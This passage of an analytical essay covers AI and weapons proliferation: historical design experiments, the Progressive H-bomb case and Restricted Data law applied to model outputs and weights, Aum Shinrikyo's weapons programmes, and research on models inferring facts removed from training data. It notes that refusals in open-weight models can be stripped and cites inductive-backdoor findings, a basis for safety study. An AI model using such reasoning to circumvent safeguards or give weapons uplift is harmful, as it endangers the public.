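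Newspapers tended to miss this distinction, and some implied that Phillips had built a bomb. In February 1977 someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to buy the design, and Phillips went to the FBI. The attempt suggests that an assembled design had some value to a government, though it isn't evidence that this one was sound. Wellerstein argues that Phillips, like the Livermore designers, was a beginner working on paper and had little reason to be confident in the result.

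### What a language model would replace

The Livermore physicists had to find their sources, learn several unfamiliar fields and decide what to keep. This is the part that alarmed Dyson, and it is where a language model would save the most work, because it can do much of this in hours. The blacked-out bibliography therefore protects less than it did in 1967, although a model's selection would not come with the assurance that someone had already completed a design from it.

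An AI model might help even more with knowing what to ask. Dobson and colleagues recalled that coming up with the right questions was a major part of the problem, and the staff made it harder by answering only what they were asked. Chatbots tend to offer context and corrections that the user did not request. Developers train commercial models to refuse this kind of help with weapons, so the comparison applies only to a model without such limits, and its corrections would have to be right.

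Computing power is no longer scarce as it was in 1964, and AI models can write the programs. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that simulation can increasingly replace work that once required many people or full-scale tests. Wellerstein was much more doubtful about simulating a particular weapon from first principles. He said American and Soviet designers trusted their equations because they had calibrated them against a long record of nuclear explosions. Faster computers do not supply that test data. After the participants had done their calculations, Eby and Germain found that better codes gave different results.

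This is also why a model could replace only some of the expert judgement. It could challenge weak reasoning and spot inconsistencies, as a well-read colleague would have done if the physicists had had one. It could not replace Livermore's assessment, which relied on classified codes. A team working with a model today might finish much sooner than Dobson and Selden but be just as unsure whether its design was any good.

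### The barrier the experiment left out

The rules excluded the production of nuclear material, but the 1967 report estimated its cost and called it the major expense of the weapon. A plant would cost about $60 million, and running it would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. A separate complex for making the weapons would need a staff of about 400. The design took three person-years, which is about two days' work for a staff of that size.

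The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) therefore called access to this material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. One reason is that the essential ingredients do not exist in noticeable quantities in nature, as Bunn and Wier (2006) point out in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*. Allison and Herzog also note that making the material usually takes large facilities or produces detectable emissions, whereas a state can do the final work on a weapon in small laboratories that are hard to detect. Inspectors have long concentrated on the material for this reason.

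The argument is weaker for a group that steals or buys material instead of making it. In 2006, Peter Zimmerman and Jeffrey Lewis estimated that a terrorist group doing this would spend about $5.4 million in total, less than a tenth of the price of the plant in the Livermore report. The group's remaining obstacles would be design and manufacture. Selden thought terrorists could build a bomb if they were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Taylor, who had the same worry, concluded that governments should guard the material better, which works even if design information is already public.

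AI might also make production easier to hide. Allison and Herzog suggest that AI models could advise on making the material as well as on design, and that combining them with 3D printing could help states get round export controls. They modelled a race between technologies that help states build weapons secretly and technologies that help others detect them. Their basic version assumes an average of one secret attempt every twenty years, or 0.5 per decade. If the technologies that help proliferators double in capability every three years, 0.17 attempts per decade go undetected, about a third of the total. If they double every seven months, 0.40 go undetected, or four-fifths.

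Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and they chose plausible values for several inputs because data were lacking. The increase comes largely from assuming that progress in AI also makes it easier to hide a nuclear programme, which is the point in dispute. Even in their fastest case, material and production capacity limit what better design tools can achieve.

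Allison and Herzog also discuss Montgomery's more optimistic view that states will struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they often did with earlier ones. They reply that general-purpose AI is already so common that most states will have people who can use it. Their reply is more convincing for design and calculation than for producing nuclear material, since a country with many skilled AI users may still have nobody who has run a reactor or a processing plant.

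## The Progressive case and whether an AI's answer can be born secret

The Atomic Energy Act, which kept the Livermore physicists inside the laboratory's fence, also applies to private citizens. In 1979 the government used it to stop a magazine from printing an article that a journalist had pieced together from published material and interviews. Two Princeton researchers now argue that the Act could also cover an AI model's answers. They rely mainly on the magazine case as precedent, though it leaves more legal questions open than it seems to.

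### What the Act makes secret

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and replaced it in 1954. Its main category is Restricted Data, which, according to the Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997), covers all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Data leaves the category only when officials declassify or remove it. They have done this for almost all data on energy production, so the category now applies mainly to weapons and the material that goes into them.

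Information counts as Restricted Data because of its subject alone, regardless of who produced it or what sources they used. Unlike ordinary national security information, it is secret without any official's decision and stays secret until an official releases it. This is the born-secret doctrine, which the department calls "born classified". By contrast, the general rules at the time of the magazine case, set out in President Carter's 1978 executive order, barred officials from classifying private research that used no classified information, unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The House Committee on Government Operations quotes that rule in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a study of how the government came to control ideas it had not paid for.

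Read literally, the category is very broad. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code defines "design" to include plans, drawings, and the research and development data pertinent to them. The definition does not require the data to be correct, so a student's unworkable sketch of a bomb would seem to qualify.

Having such an idea is not a crime, however. Section 2274 of Title 42 covers communicating Restricted Data, even to one person. The maximum sentence is life in prison for someone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and ten years for someone who only has "reason to believe" that the data will be used that way. Acquiring Restricted Data is a separate offence that requires such intent, so a person who looks for it out of curiosity does not commit it. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop anyone who is about to break the Act, as the government did in 1979.

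### A journalist looks for the secret

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors, Erwin Knoll and Samuel Day, commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, to write about the secrecy around nuclear weapons production. In a June recording from Minnesota Public Radio (1979), Knoll said their working hypothesis was that the secrecy might be a sham. He thought it was convenient for the government when people asked awkward questions. In Honolulu, for example, the Navy had refused on security grounds to file an environmental impact statement for a construction project, and a federal judge had upheld the refusal.

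Morland read the published literature and interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees. By the end of February 1979 he had finished an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. This took him at most fourteen months, compared with about three person-years for the Livermore design, but his task was much smaller. He only had to explain the weapon, while the Livermore team had to produce a design that others could check by calculation.

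The interviews complicate the claim that all the information Morland pieced together was public. He was talking to the kind of people whom Livermore had allowed to answer its physicists only in writing. Even without being told a secret, he could learn something he wouldn't have found in a library if a weapons scientist corrected one guess and let another pass.

On 27 February Day sent the article to the Department of Energy for a check of its technical accuracy. Officials decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data. On 2 March one of them met the magazine's representatives and offered to help rewrite the secret passages so the rest could be published. The magazine replied that it would publish the article unchanged unless a court stopped it, and the government sued on 8 March. The first judge withdrew because he was a friend of the magazine. His replacement, Robert Warren of Milwaukee,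 temporarily barred publication on 9 March.

### What each side claimed

Warren (1979) summarised the government's two arguments in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. The first was that the article contained a core of information that had never been published. The second was that the government could censor even public-domain facts if someone had combined them into a whole that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm, because the concepts were "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". This second argument applied the mosaic theory to a private citizen's writing instead of the government's own files.

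The physicist Hans Bethe swore for the government that the article's main concepts were not in the public literature. He also did not believe that scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission had applied the same rule to Bethe's own writing when it persuaded *Scientific American* to burn 3,000 printed copies containing his article about the hydrogen bomb. In 1979 one of the defence's experts cited an article by Bethe as a source.

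The magazine replied that any diligent person could find everything in the article, and that other countries already had the information or could get it. Case papers in *The United States vs. The Progressive* include an expert opinion that many competent scientists, at home or abroad, might well reach the same result from public documents and ordinary reasoning. The same papers locate the basic "secret" in two passages totalling eleven lines. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* gives the article's length as 3,350 words. Assuming ten words to a typed line, the dispute largely concerned roughly 3 percent of the article.

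The court heard part of the case in closed session. Morland and the editors could not attend because they had refused security clearances, which would have restricted what they could write afterwards. Their lawyers attended but could not tell them what was said.

### Why Warren stopped publication

Courts are very reluctant to ban a publication in advance, a remedy known as prior restraint, and Warren believed he was the first American judge to impose one in this way. Some of what the article disclosed had already appeared in scattered public sources, but he found that other concepts, vital to the weapon, had not. He added that the author's skill would matter even if more of the material were public, because Morland had needed enough expertise to tell relevant information from irrelevant, and had asked the right questions or made the right guesses.

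Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb would still take a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists. But he thought it could save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from blind alleys. He pointed out that only five countries had the weapon some twenty-six years after the first American test. He also noted that a French team in the late 1930s had overlooked an idea that now seems elementary, and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

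In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought his case was different because the Pentagon Papers were about past events, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had applied. The Atomic Energy Act did apply in his case, and he read the Act's word "communicates" to include publication in a magazine.

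Finally, Warren compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly stopped the magazine, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but somebody could later put that right. If he wrongly allowed publication, he could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This comparison depends almost entirely on the size of the harm. Suppose a nuclear war is ten million times worse than censoring one article. The argument then favours censorship if the article adds more than one chance in ten million of a war, and no expert could have proved that it added less. Warren did partially estimate the likelihood of harm when he found that publication could help certain countries get the weapon sooner, but he did not say which countries or how much sooner.

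Before issuing the injunction, the judge gave the two sides a few hours to accept mediation by a panel that would include weapons scientists and journalists. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested the mediation, warning that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The parties did not agree, and the ban took effect at the end of March.

### How the case ended

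The magazine appealed, but others published first. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's own account, describes nuclear "hobbyists" who set out to prove that the information was not secret. One of them, Charles Hansen, wrote a letter about it. The government went to court against the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper, but on 16 September *The Press Connection*, another Madison paper, printed the letter in full. The government then dropped its case against the magazine, saying that a Madison newspaper had published Restricted Data. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October in a one-word ruling, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), and *The Progressive* then ran Morland's article. The ban had delayed the release of the information by just over six months.

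Hansen's letter is weaker evidence for the magazine than it looks. By September, anyone who followed the news knew that a secret existed and that a journalist without a clearance had apparently found it. Dobson had called that sort of knowledge a big advantage over the wartime bomb designers. Warren revealed more by publishing his findings that the article contained concepts vital to the weapon and that no public source correctly described the type used by the United States. Day had asked the government to check whether Morland was right, and readers of the opinion could infer that he largely was.

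The case has little value as legal precedent. Warren issued only a preliminary injunction, which required the government to show a reasonable likelihood of winning. No appeals court reviewed his reasoning, no other court has to follow it, and nobody was convicted. He also did not decide whether a compilation of purely public facts can be Restricted Data, because he found that some of the important concepts were not public. His remarks about Morland's skill suggest that he might have said yes. The case still provides one judge's view that the Act is constitutional on such facts and applies to a magazine, and evidence that the government will sue under it.

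### From a magazine to a model's answer

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Kylie Zhang, who studies AI and law at Princeton, and Peter Henderson, a professor there, reason that because the Act covers data on weapon design whatever its origin, it should make no difference that a model produced the data. If a model's output contained instructions for a nuclear bomb, the output could therefore communicate Restricted Data, even if the model had put it together from public sources. They think there would be a "high chance" of liability. They add that federal officials who suspected that a model's outputs contained nuclear secrets could subpoena its developer to examine them.

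The literal wording of the Act supports the first step, but establishing liability is harder. Zhang and Henderson rely on the government's argument about concepts disclosed together as if Warren had adopted it for public facts, but his finding was narrower. A model cannot be criminally liable, so prosecutors would also have to show that a person or company communicated the answer. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers is the obvious candidate, but the developer of a model that a user has downloaded may not know that anybody asked the question.

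The developer's state of mind also matters. Few developers intend to injure the United States, so the question is whether they had "reason to believe" that the data would be used to do so. Zhang and Henderson read Warren as having assumed that the magazine had such reason once he found the information dangerous. A court that did the same for AI could look at developers' own warnings. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic wrote that it was substantially closer to models posing real CBRN risks than it had been a year earlier.

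This is the weakest part of their argument. Officials had told Day and Knoll, by telephone and then in person, that this article contained Restricted Data and that printing it would help other nations. A developer who has published a general warning about future models knows much less about any given answer. Treating the warning as proof of knowledge would also give developers a reason to stop publishing warnings. The argument would be stronger if a government tester told a company that its model produced Restricted Data and the company released the model anyway.

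A developer can hardly determine its legal position alone, because the designs needed to check whether an answer is accurate are secret. Someone with a clearance has to make the comparison. Zhang and Henderson observe that a few large companies may manage this through informal contacts with the government, but that smaller ones need a formal procedure.

### Can the weights be secret?

Zhang and Henderson suggest that a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, might themselves be born secret if they contain nuclear information that the public can extract. This matters most for open-weight models. A company that runs a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the filters, and the company cannot recall the copies. Zhang and Henderson also raise the possibility that only the weights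 "attributable to" the nuclear information would be secret.

The weights that produce a restricted answer are hard to isolate, because many weights contribute to each answer and the same ones may be needed for ordinary physics. In 1979 the government could mark the lines it wanted removed and let the magazine print the rest. Nobody can yet do that reliably with a model's weights, so an order against them would probably have to cover the whole model, including its abilities in medicine, law and French.

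It is also unclear what the weights would have to contain. A model may have memorised a dangerous passage, or it may only be able to work out the answer when asked. In the second case, the information arguably does not exist until the model produces it, just as a physicist's education does not become Restricted Data just because she could use it to design a bomb. Zhang and Henderson see a related difficulty in AI systems that do research with outside tools, where it is hard to say when the synthesis becomes secret.

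Even so, the power to seek an injunction suits the release of model weights better than a chatbot's answers. Like the magazine's May issue, a release is a single event that the government can anticipate and nobody can undo. A chatbot's answer usually reaches its reader before any official could object.

### The First Amendment

A ban on bomb designs restricts speech because of its content. Under the First Amendment, courts normally allow such a restriction only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output counts as speech. Even if it does, the government would have a good argument that its interest is compelling. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court let the government forbid teaching even conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups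 were about to attack. In 2008, a federal court in Arizona upheld the indictment of an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, although he argued that code is speech.

A court might accept an order against one detailed answer, much as Warren accepted an order against some passages of an article. An order suppressing the weights of a general-purpose model because of a small fraction of its possible outputs would be far less narrowly tailored, and the government would have to explain why no smaller restriction would work. That would be even harder to explain if filtering ever became reliable in open-weight models.

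### Which government decides

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of large models liable for critical harms, including mass casualties from CBRN weapons. The governor vetoed it. Critics had said that national security was a federal matter, and Zhang and Henderson think the critics may be right about the nuclear part because of the Atomic Energy Act. Under field pre-emption, a state law is invalid if Congress has taken over its whole subject, even when a company could obey both state and federal law. Zhang and Henderson say the Act has no savings clause, a provision that would preserve state law.

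The argument applies to only part of such a bill. The Act does not cover chemical or biological weapons, so it gives no obvious reason to strike down a state's rules on them. Making a company pay after a disaster is also different from deciding which information is secret, so a court could uphold a state law that does the first and leave the second to the federal government. Congress could settle the matter by pre-empting state AI laws generally. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* reports that the House approved a moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, that Congress later removed it from the federal bill, and that Republicans tried again in November.

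Federal officials have used other tools. Commenting in 2026 on government action over Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, the US law firm Paul, Weiss described a patchwork of executive orders and export-control directives with no overarching federal regulation. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* went further, saying that the government had no specific authority to block a model's deployment and was not acting on the basis of any law. If Zhang and Henderson are right, that is too strong for the narrow class of models that would disclose Restricted Data, though nobody has tested this in court.

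Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds for when a model raises nuclear secrecy questions, and to tell developers how to test for them. But they doubt that restricting information is the right approach. They write that if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, governance should perhaps concentrate on later steps toward building a weapon. For nuclear weapons, this includes guarding nuclear material, as Taylor recommended in the 1970s.

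The Department of Energy had conceded much of this in its own 1997 review. It said that secrecy can fully protect a military plan, because an adversary cannot work one out independently, but that skilled investigators can rediscover facts of nature. Officials who classify science should therefore consider how much time and effort rediscovery would take. The department also thought that leaked information could still be worth protecting against a smaller set of adversaries. An AI model that assembles published science in an afternoon reduces the time and effort of rediscovery, and an open-weight model that anyone can download reduces the benefit of protecting information that has already leaked.

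## Aum Shinrikyo: what a well-funded group made of published science

Unlike the Livermore physicists and Howard Morland, who worked only on paper, the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo tried to make its weapons. In March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on several Tokyo subway trains. According to the US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2020*, the attack killed 13 people and caused up to 6,000 to seek medical treatment. A sarin attack on a residential area of Matsumoto the year before had killed seven and injured about 500. The group also spent years on biological weapons but seems to have harmed nobody with them. Both programmes had the same leaders, money and access to published science, so comparing them is the closest available test of what such a group can do with the open literature.

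The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the second edition of a study that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, first published in 2011. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed former members of the group, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, notes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that nobody seems to have questioned these people in detail about the biological programme before, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the weapons that had caused casualties.

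### Money, scientists and five years

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995, Bleek reports, it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties and offices in three foreign countries. It was rich enough to spend millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary election, in which it won almost no votes, and to buy land in Australia in the hope of finding uranium. The election defeat seems to have turned Asahara from preparing to survive an apocalypse to trying to start one.

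CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* puts Aum's technical staff at fewer than two dozen and its budget in the millions of dollars. The American biological weapons programme of the Second World War had around 4,500 employees and $60 million. Aum's technical staff was therefore about half a percent of the size of the American workforce, although the American figure includes people who were not scientists. Seiichi Endo, the head of Aum's biological programme, had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

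The biological programme caused no casualties. Danzig's team estimated from members' accounts that the group made 450 tonnes of its first product. Bleek reports that mice showed no ill effects from it, and that a member who fell into a tank and nearly drowned did not become ill. The group still sprayed it around Tokyo in 1990, and nobody noticed. It tried a second agent in 1992 and 1993, then returned to the first, again without success. Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

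The chemical programme was already under way in 1990, when police arrested three leaders for buying land fraudulently. The police did not know that the group was building a chemical weapons plant there, but the leaders expected a raid and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. The Matsumoto attack came about four years later. By then the police had found evidence that the group was making chemical weapons, but according to a newspaper column quoted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011), no Japanese law specifically banned the manufacture of poison gas.

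### Why chemistry went better than biology

CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that when Danzig presented the study, he explained that biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", while in chemistry a properly trained person can "follow the recipe". He pointed out that Endo was a virologist, not a bacteriologist, and so lacked the right experience. The chemists could also buy the equipment and materials they needed on the open market.

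That last advantage complicates the comparison. Bleek thinks the biological efforts most likely failed because the group never obtained a harmful organism. It had avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that investigators could trace an order. If the starting material was harmless, the failure was partly one of supply, and the later steps were never really tested. Bleek expects that the group would have failed at those too because its work was so crude. He calls the outcome overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it.

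Bad management is another possible explanation for the biological programme's failure. According to the study's summary, which Wittes reprinted, a small circle of leaders did most of the important work themselves. This kept the programmes secret but cut them off from people with the right skills, and it gave power to some who were poor judges of the science. CNAS reports that the same leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. A lack of information doesn't explain why the group sprayed a liquid after its own test had shown no effect. But the chemical programme had the same leaders and the same secrecy, and it killed 20 people in the two sarin attacks. Bad management can explain why both programmes wasted so much effort, but it does less to explain why only the chemical one worked.

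A shortage of published science is an even weaker explanation for the group's failure. Danzig and his colleagues speculate that the group planned to use a laboratory technique on which scientists had already published. Bleek considers that technique almost certainly beyond the members' abilities. If both are right, the group had found relevant research and understood its purpose but could not carry it out. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, had already remarked that the group failed despite its impressive resources and dedicated personnel.

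### The argument from tacit knowledge

Cases like this one support an argument about weapons that scholars first made about nuclear ones. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, drawing on interviews with bomb designers, argued that design depends on judgement that people acquire by working alongside one another. If a generation stopped designing bombs, their successors would have to reinvent part of the craft, even with full archives, so the world could in this limited sense uninvent nuclear weapons. Frank's complaint that the Livermore physicists had no talented colleagues to criticise their ideas is consistent with this argument.

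Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case for biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which gives organisation as much weight as individual skill. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, cites the book for the finding that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret held back the Soviet and Iraqi state programmes, so the problem was not limited to amateurs.

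Applied to AI, the argument has two premises: making a working weapon takes skills that people learn only through practice and personal contact, and a language model, which produces text, cannot pass those skills on. If both are true, a model can't supply what Aum was missing.

It follows that models should help more with planning than with laboratory work, and more with chemical weapons than with biological ones. They should also help a trained person in the right field more than a beginner, because the trained person already has the skills that the text leaves out. With a good model, Aum would have written a better plan but still failed in the laboratory. Researchers have since tested some of these predictions in a laboratory trial with novices.

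### Barriers a model might lower

Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, accepts that tacit knowledge matters but expects AI models to help with some of it. He divides it into three kinds. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory for handling a pipette, and models help little with it. Weak tacit knowledge is what an expert could explain but nobody has bothered to write down, such as small adjustments to a procedure. Communal tacit knowledge is spread across specialists in different fields, none of whom has all of it. Sandbrink expects models to help with the weak and communal kinds, and he thinks laboratory robots may eventually reduce the need for the somatic kind.

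Sandbrink also uses Aum as an example. One hypothesis is that it failed because Endo misunderstood something basic about the agent he was working on. In June 2023 ChatGPT readily explained the point. A textbook would have explained it too, but Endo would have had to know to look it up. Sandbrink claims that a model can point users to questions they did not think to ask, which the staff at Livermore deliberately avoided doing for their physicists.

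The study's findings suggest a stronger version of his case. Aum had to choose between secrecy and expertise, because every specialist it recruited was another person who might talk. A group can get advice in many specialisms from a model without recruiting anyone, and Sandbrink argues that AI systems able to do scientific work on their own would particularly help small covert groups. However, a company that runs a model can keep records of what users ask, so a group that wouldn't order from a supplier for fear of being traced might not trust a chatbot either. Running an open-weight model on the group's own computers would remove that worry.

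In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments wrongly assume that a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, and that this assumption may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also cite past efforts to document the steps of producing viruses.

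The Norwegian example, presumably that of Anders Breivik, shows that a determined person can do difficult technical work without being apprenticed to an expert. It is weak evidence about biology, because he was doing chemistry, where Danzig already thought a trained person could follow a recipe. Breivik's manifesto also advocated biological weapons, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained the bacterium he wrote about or could have produced it.

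The written procedures are better evidence because they concern biology directly. They also show that knowledge can stop being tacit, which the argument from tacit knowledge tends to neglect. Once a skilled person writes down what she does, films it or answers a beginner's questions about it, some of it becomes explicit, and a model can learn from the record. An estimate of how much is tacit can therefore go out of date. But a written procedure doesn't by itself establish that a beginner could follow it, because the expert who wrote it may have left out things she no longer notices doing. The only way to find out is for someone without her experience to try.

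### Is troubleshooting advice tacit knowledge?

Much of the disagreement is about what happens when a procedure fails. Suppose a beginner's bread will not rise. She calls a baker, who asks how warm the kitchen is and how the dough feels, then tells her to wait another two hours. The baker may never have written this rule down, but he can state it when asked. The beginner still has to judge how the dough feels, and if she describes it wrongly, she will get the wrong advice.

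The baker's advice is weak tacit knowledge in Sandbrink's sense, and there is no good reason to think a language model couldn't give it. CSIS reports that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting complex laboratory protocols, and developers have released much stronger models since. Troubleshooting therefore no longer belongs among the skills that only apprenticeship can teach.

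The tacit knowledge that remains is narrower. A test question describes what went wrong, so its writer has already noticed the problem and decided which details matter. Beginners in a laboratory have to do that themselves, and they may not realise that anything is wrong. A model that can examine photographs or video makes this easier, but somebody still has to point the camera at the right thing and make the correction by hand. These skills come with practice, which takes time and materials, so on this view a lack of tacit knowledge delays a group more than it stops it.

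In a passage quoted by Fox News, Danzig and colleagues wrote that terrorists "need time" and will use it for trial and error, and that "trial and error entail risk". Even the very lax Japanese police disrupted Aum's work several times, partly because the group's leaders kept expecting raids that did not come. Good troubleshooting advice would mean fewer failed attempts, and so fewer chances for an accident, a neighbour's complaint or a police visit.

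Advice helps only people who will act on it, though. Aum had its own evidence that its first biological product was harmless. A model would probably have advised Endo to stop and check his starting material, but he would then have had to tell Asahara that the product didn't work.

### What one group's history can show

Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread aerosolised biological weapons or anthrax: Aum's and the anthrax letters sent to the American media and Congress in 2001. The letters killed five people, and the FBI concluded that an Army biodefence scientist had sent them. If the FBI was right, an experienced specialist succeeded where an amateur organisation with far more money had failed, as the argument from tacit knowledge would lead us to expect. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate. Even if ten independent groups had tried and all had failed, the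 true chance of success could be as high as one in four, because ten failures in a row would then still happen about once in eighteen times.

People have nevertheless drawn large conclusions from both Aum's chemical success and its biological failure. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, describes how the group became the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services and policymakers. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that after the Tokyo attack, senior figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years. About 25 years later, no terrorist group had carried out an attack on the scale they had in mind. They wrongly treated Aum's chemical success as the start of a trend. It would be just as careless to assume from its biological failure that such efforts will always fail, because Aum worked with 1990s tools and had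 no AI to consult.

The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because historians mostly get to study groups that were violent or clumsy enough to end up in court. Aum's biological attacks went unrecognised when they happened. In 1993, neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of its buildings and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. If the group had given up on weapons that year, its biological programme might still be unknown. The work may be harder than the known cases suggest if other groups tried, failed and quietly stopped, or easier if careful groups made progress without being caught. Bleek warns that Aum's failures had as much to do with its bungling as with the difficulty of the task.

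According to experts whose discussions the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised, tacit knowledge also makes the biological risks of AI hard to measure, as do uncertain data and conditions that vary from place to place. A written test can be repeated with every new model, but it measures only knowledge that someone has written down.

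## Can a model infer what was removed from its training data?

A language model's training text doesn't include skills that nobody has written down. Developers can try to keep out written weapons knowledge too, through data filtering, which means removing chosen documents before training the model. The usual alternative is to train a finished model to refuse dangerous questions, but the knowledge stays in its weights, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can undo the refusals. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* argues that even a model that never refuses is unlikely to be much help if it never learned the dangerous material.

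Mosaic risk threatens this plan because filters check documents one at a time, and the text they leave in may imply what they take out, as in the payroll example. Even if a filter deletes every page that states a dangerous fact, somebody could still work it out from the ordinary laboratory methods and background science that remain. To study whether models can make this kind of inference, researchers have hidden harmless facts from them instead.

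### Working out a city from its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) reports the most direct test. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on short records, each giving the distance or compass direction between a place called "City 50337" and a known city, for example 16,900 km to Sydney. The place was Paris, but its name was not in any record. The researchers then asked the model which city it was, without showing it any of the records.

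One distance puts the place somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A circle around another known city crosses the first at two points, and a third circle shows which point is right. Someone with a globe could therefore find the place from three exact records. But the researchers added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances and rounded the results. They also left out known cities within 2,000 km, so that no single record would reveal the place. They coded São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos in the same way, with about 5,000 records for each city.

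The model named the right city 56 percent of the time. It could also use what it had worked out to pick a local dish from a list with four dishes from neighbouring countries, giving the right one an average probability of 57 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. This is called out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts learned in training, without seeing them in the prompt, to draw a conclusion that no training document states. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they addressed the model as that chatbot, it replied in German.

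The city task was easier than recovering a deleted fact. An instruction attached to every record stated that the codes stood for real cities, which specified the kind of answer required. The model had also already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it. The researchers chose famous cities because obscure ones had not worked. When the true city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the records included distances to nearby Turkish cities. A fact that a filter has removed would be more like Ankara than Paris, since the model would have been trained on little or no text about it.

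### Coins, functions and hidden digits

Treutlein and colleagues set four other tasks. In one, each training record gave the result of a single coin flip, and the model had to learn whether a biased coin favoured one side 70 or 80 percent of the time. Telling the two apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the model had to combine evidence from many records. Every model preferred the answer 80 percent, so a user who simply asked would have got the same answer from all of them. But the models trained on the 80 percent coin preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use this difference to identify which coin had been used to train 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

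Another task gave the model inputs and outputs of 19 simple arithmetic functions. The model could often write down the rule, even an unusual one such as adding 883, but it struggled with rules that both multiplied and added. When it had to apply two inferred rules one after the other, it beat the baseline by only 6 percent, which suggests that building a long plan from inferred facts would be difficult.

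In a harder version, the records mixed two unnamed functions. The models beat chance at identifying the pair but still did badly. In the last task, the model had to infer hidden ones and zeros after seeing only sums of them. GPT-3.5 gave the correct digit a probability of 80 percent on average, against 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. They took this as a sign that the ability may grow with scale, though they could not see how OpenAI had built either model.

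Treutlein and colleagues also put the records in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them. The model did worse this way on every task, and it essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the hidden digits. This suggests that the trained models had worked out the answers during training, not when someone asked. But the prompt held at most 200 records, compared with thousands in the training data, and the researchers did not let the model reason in writing. Models can now read far more text at once and reason about it at length, so the result is weak evidence about whether training or prompting is the greater danger today.

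The researchers thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer removed information where safety was at stake, because the reasoning would have to be much more complex. The records they used were also unusually clean. Real training data might contain a handful of hints about a dangerous fact among billions of irrelevant sentences, although the researchers noted that its variety could also help a model.

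Later experiments have found similar effects with other kinds of clue. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a 2025 result in which a model trained on insecure code could describe its own code as insecure. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, training on 90 harmless biographical details, none of which identified Hitler, led a model to adopt his persona.

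### Joining two facts learned separately

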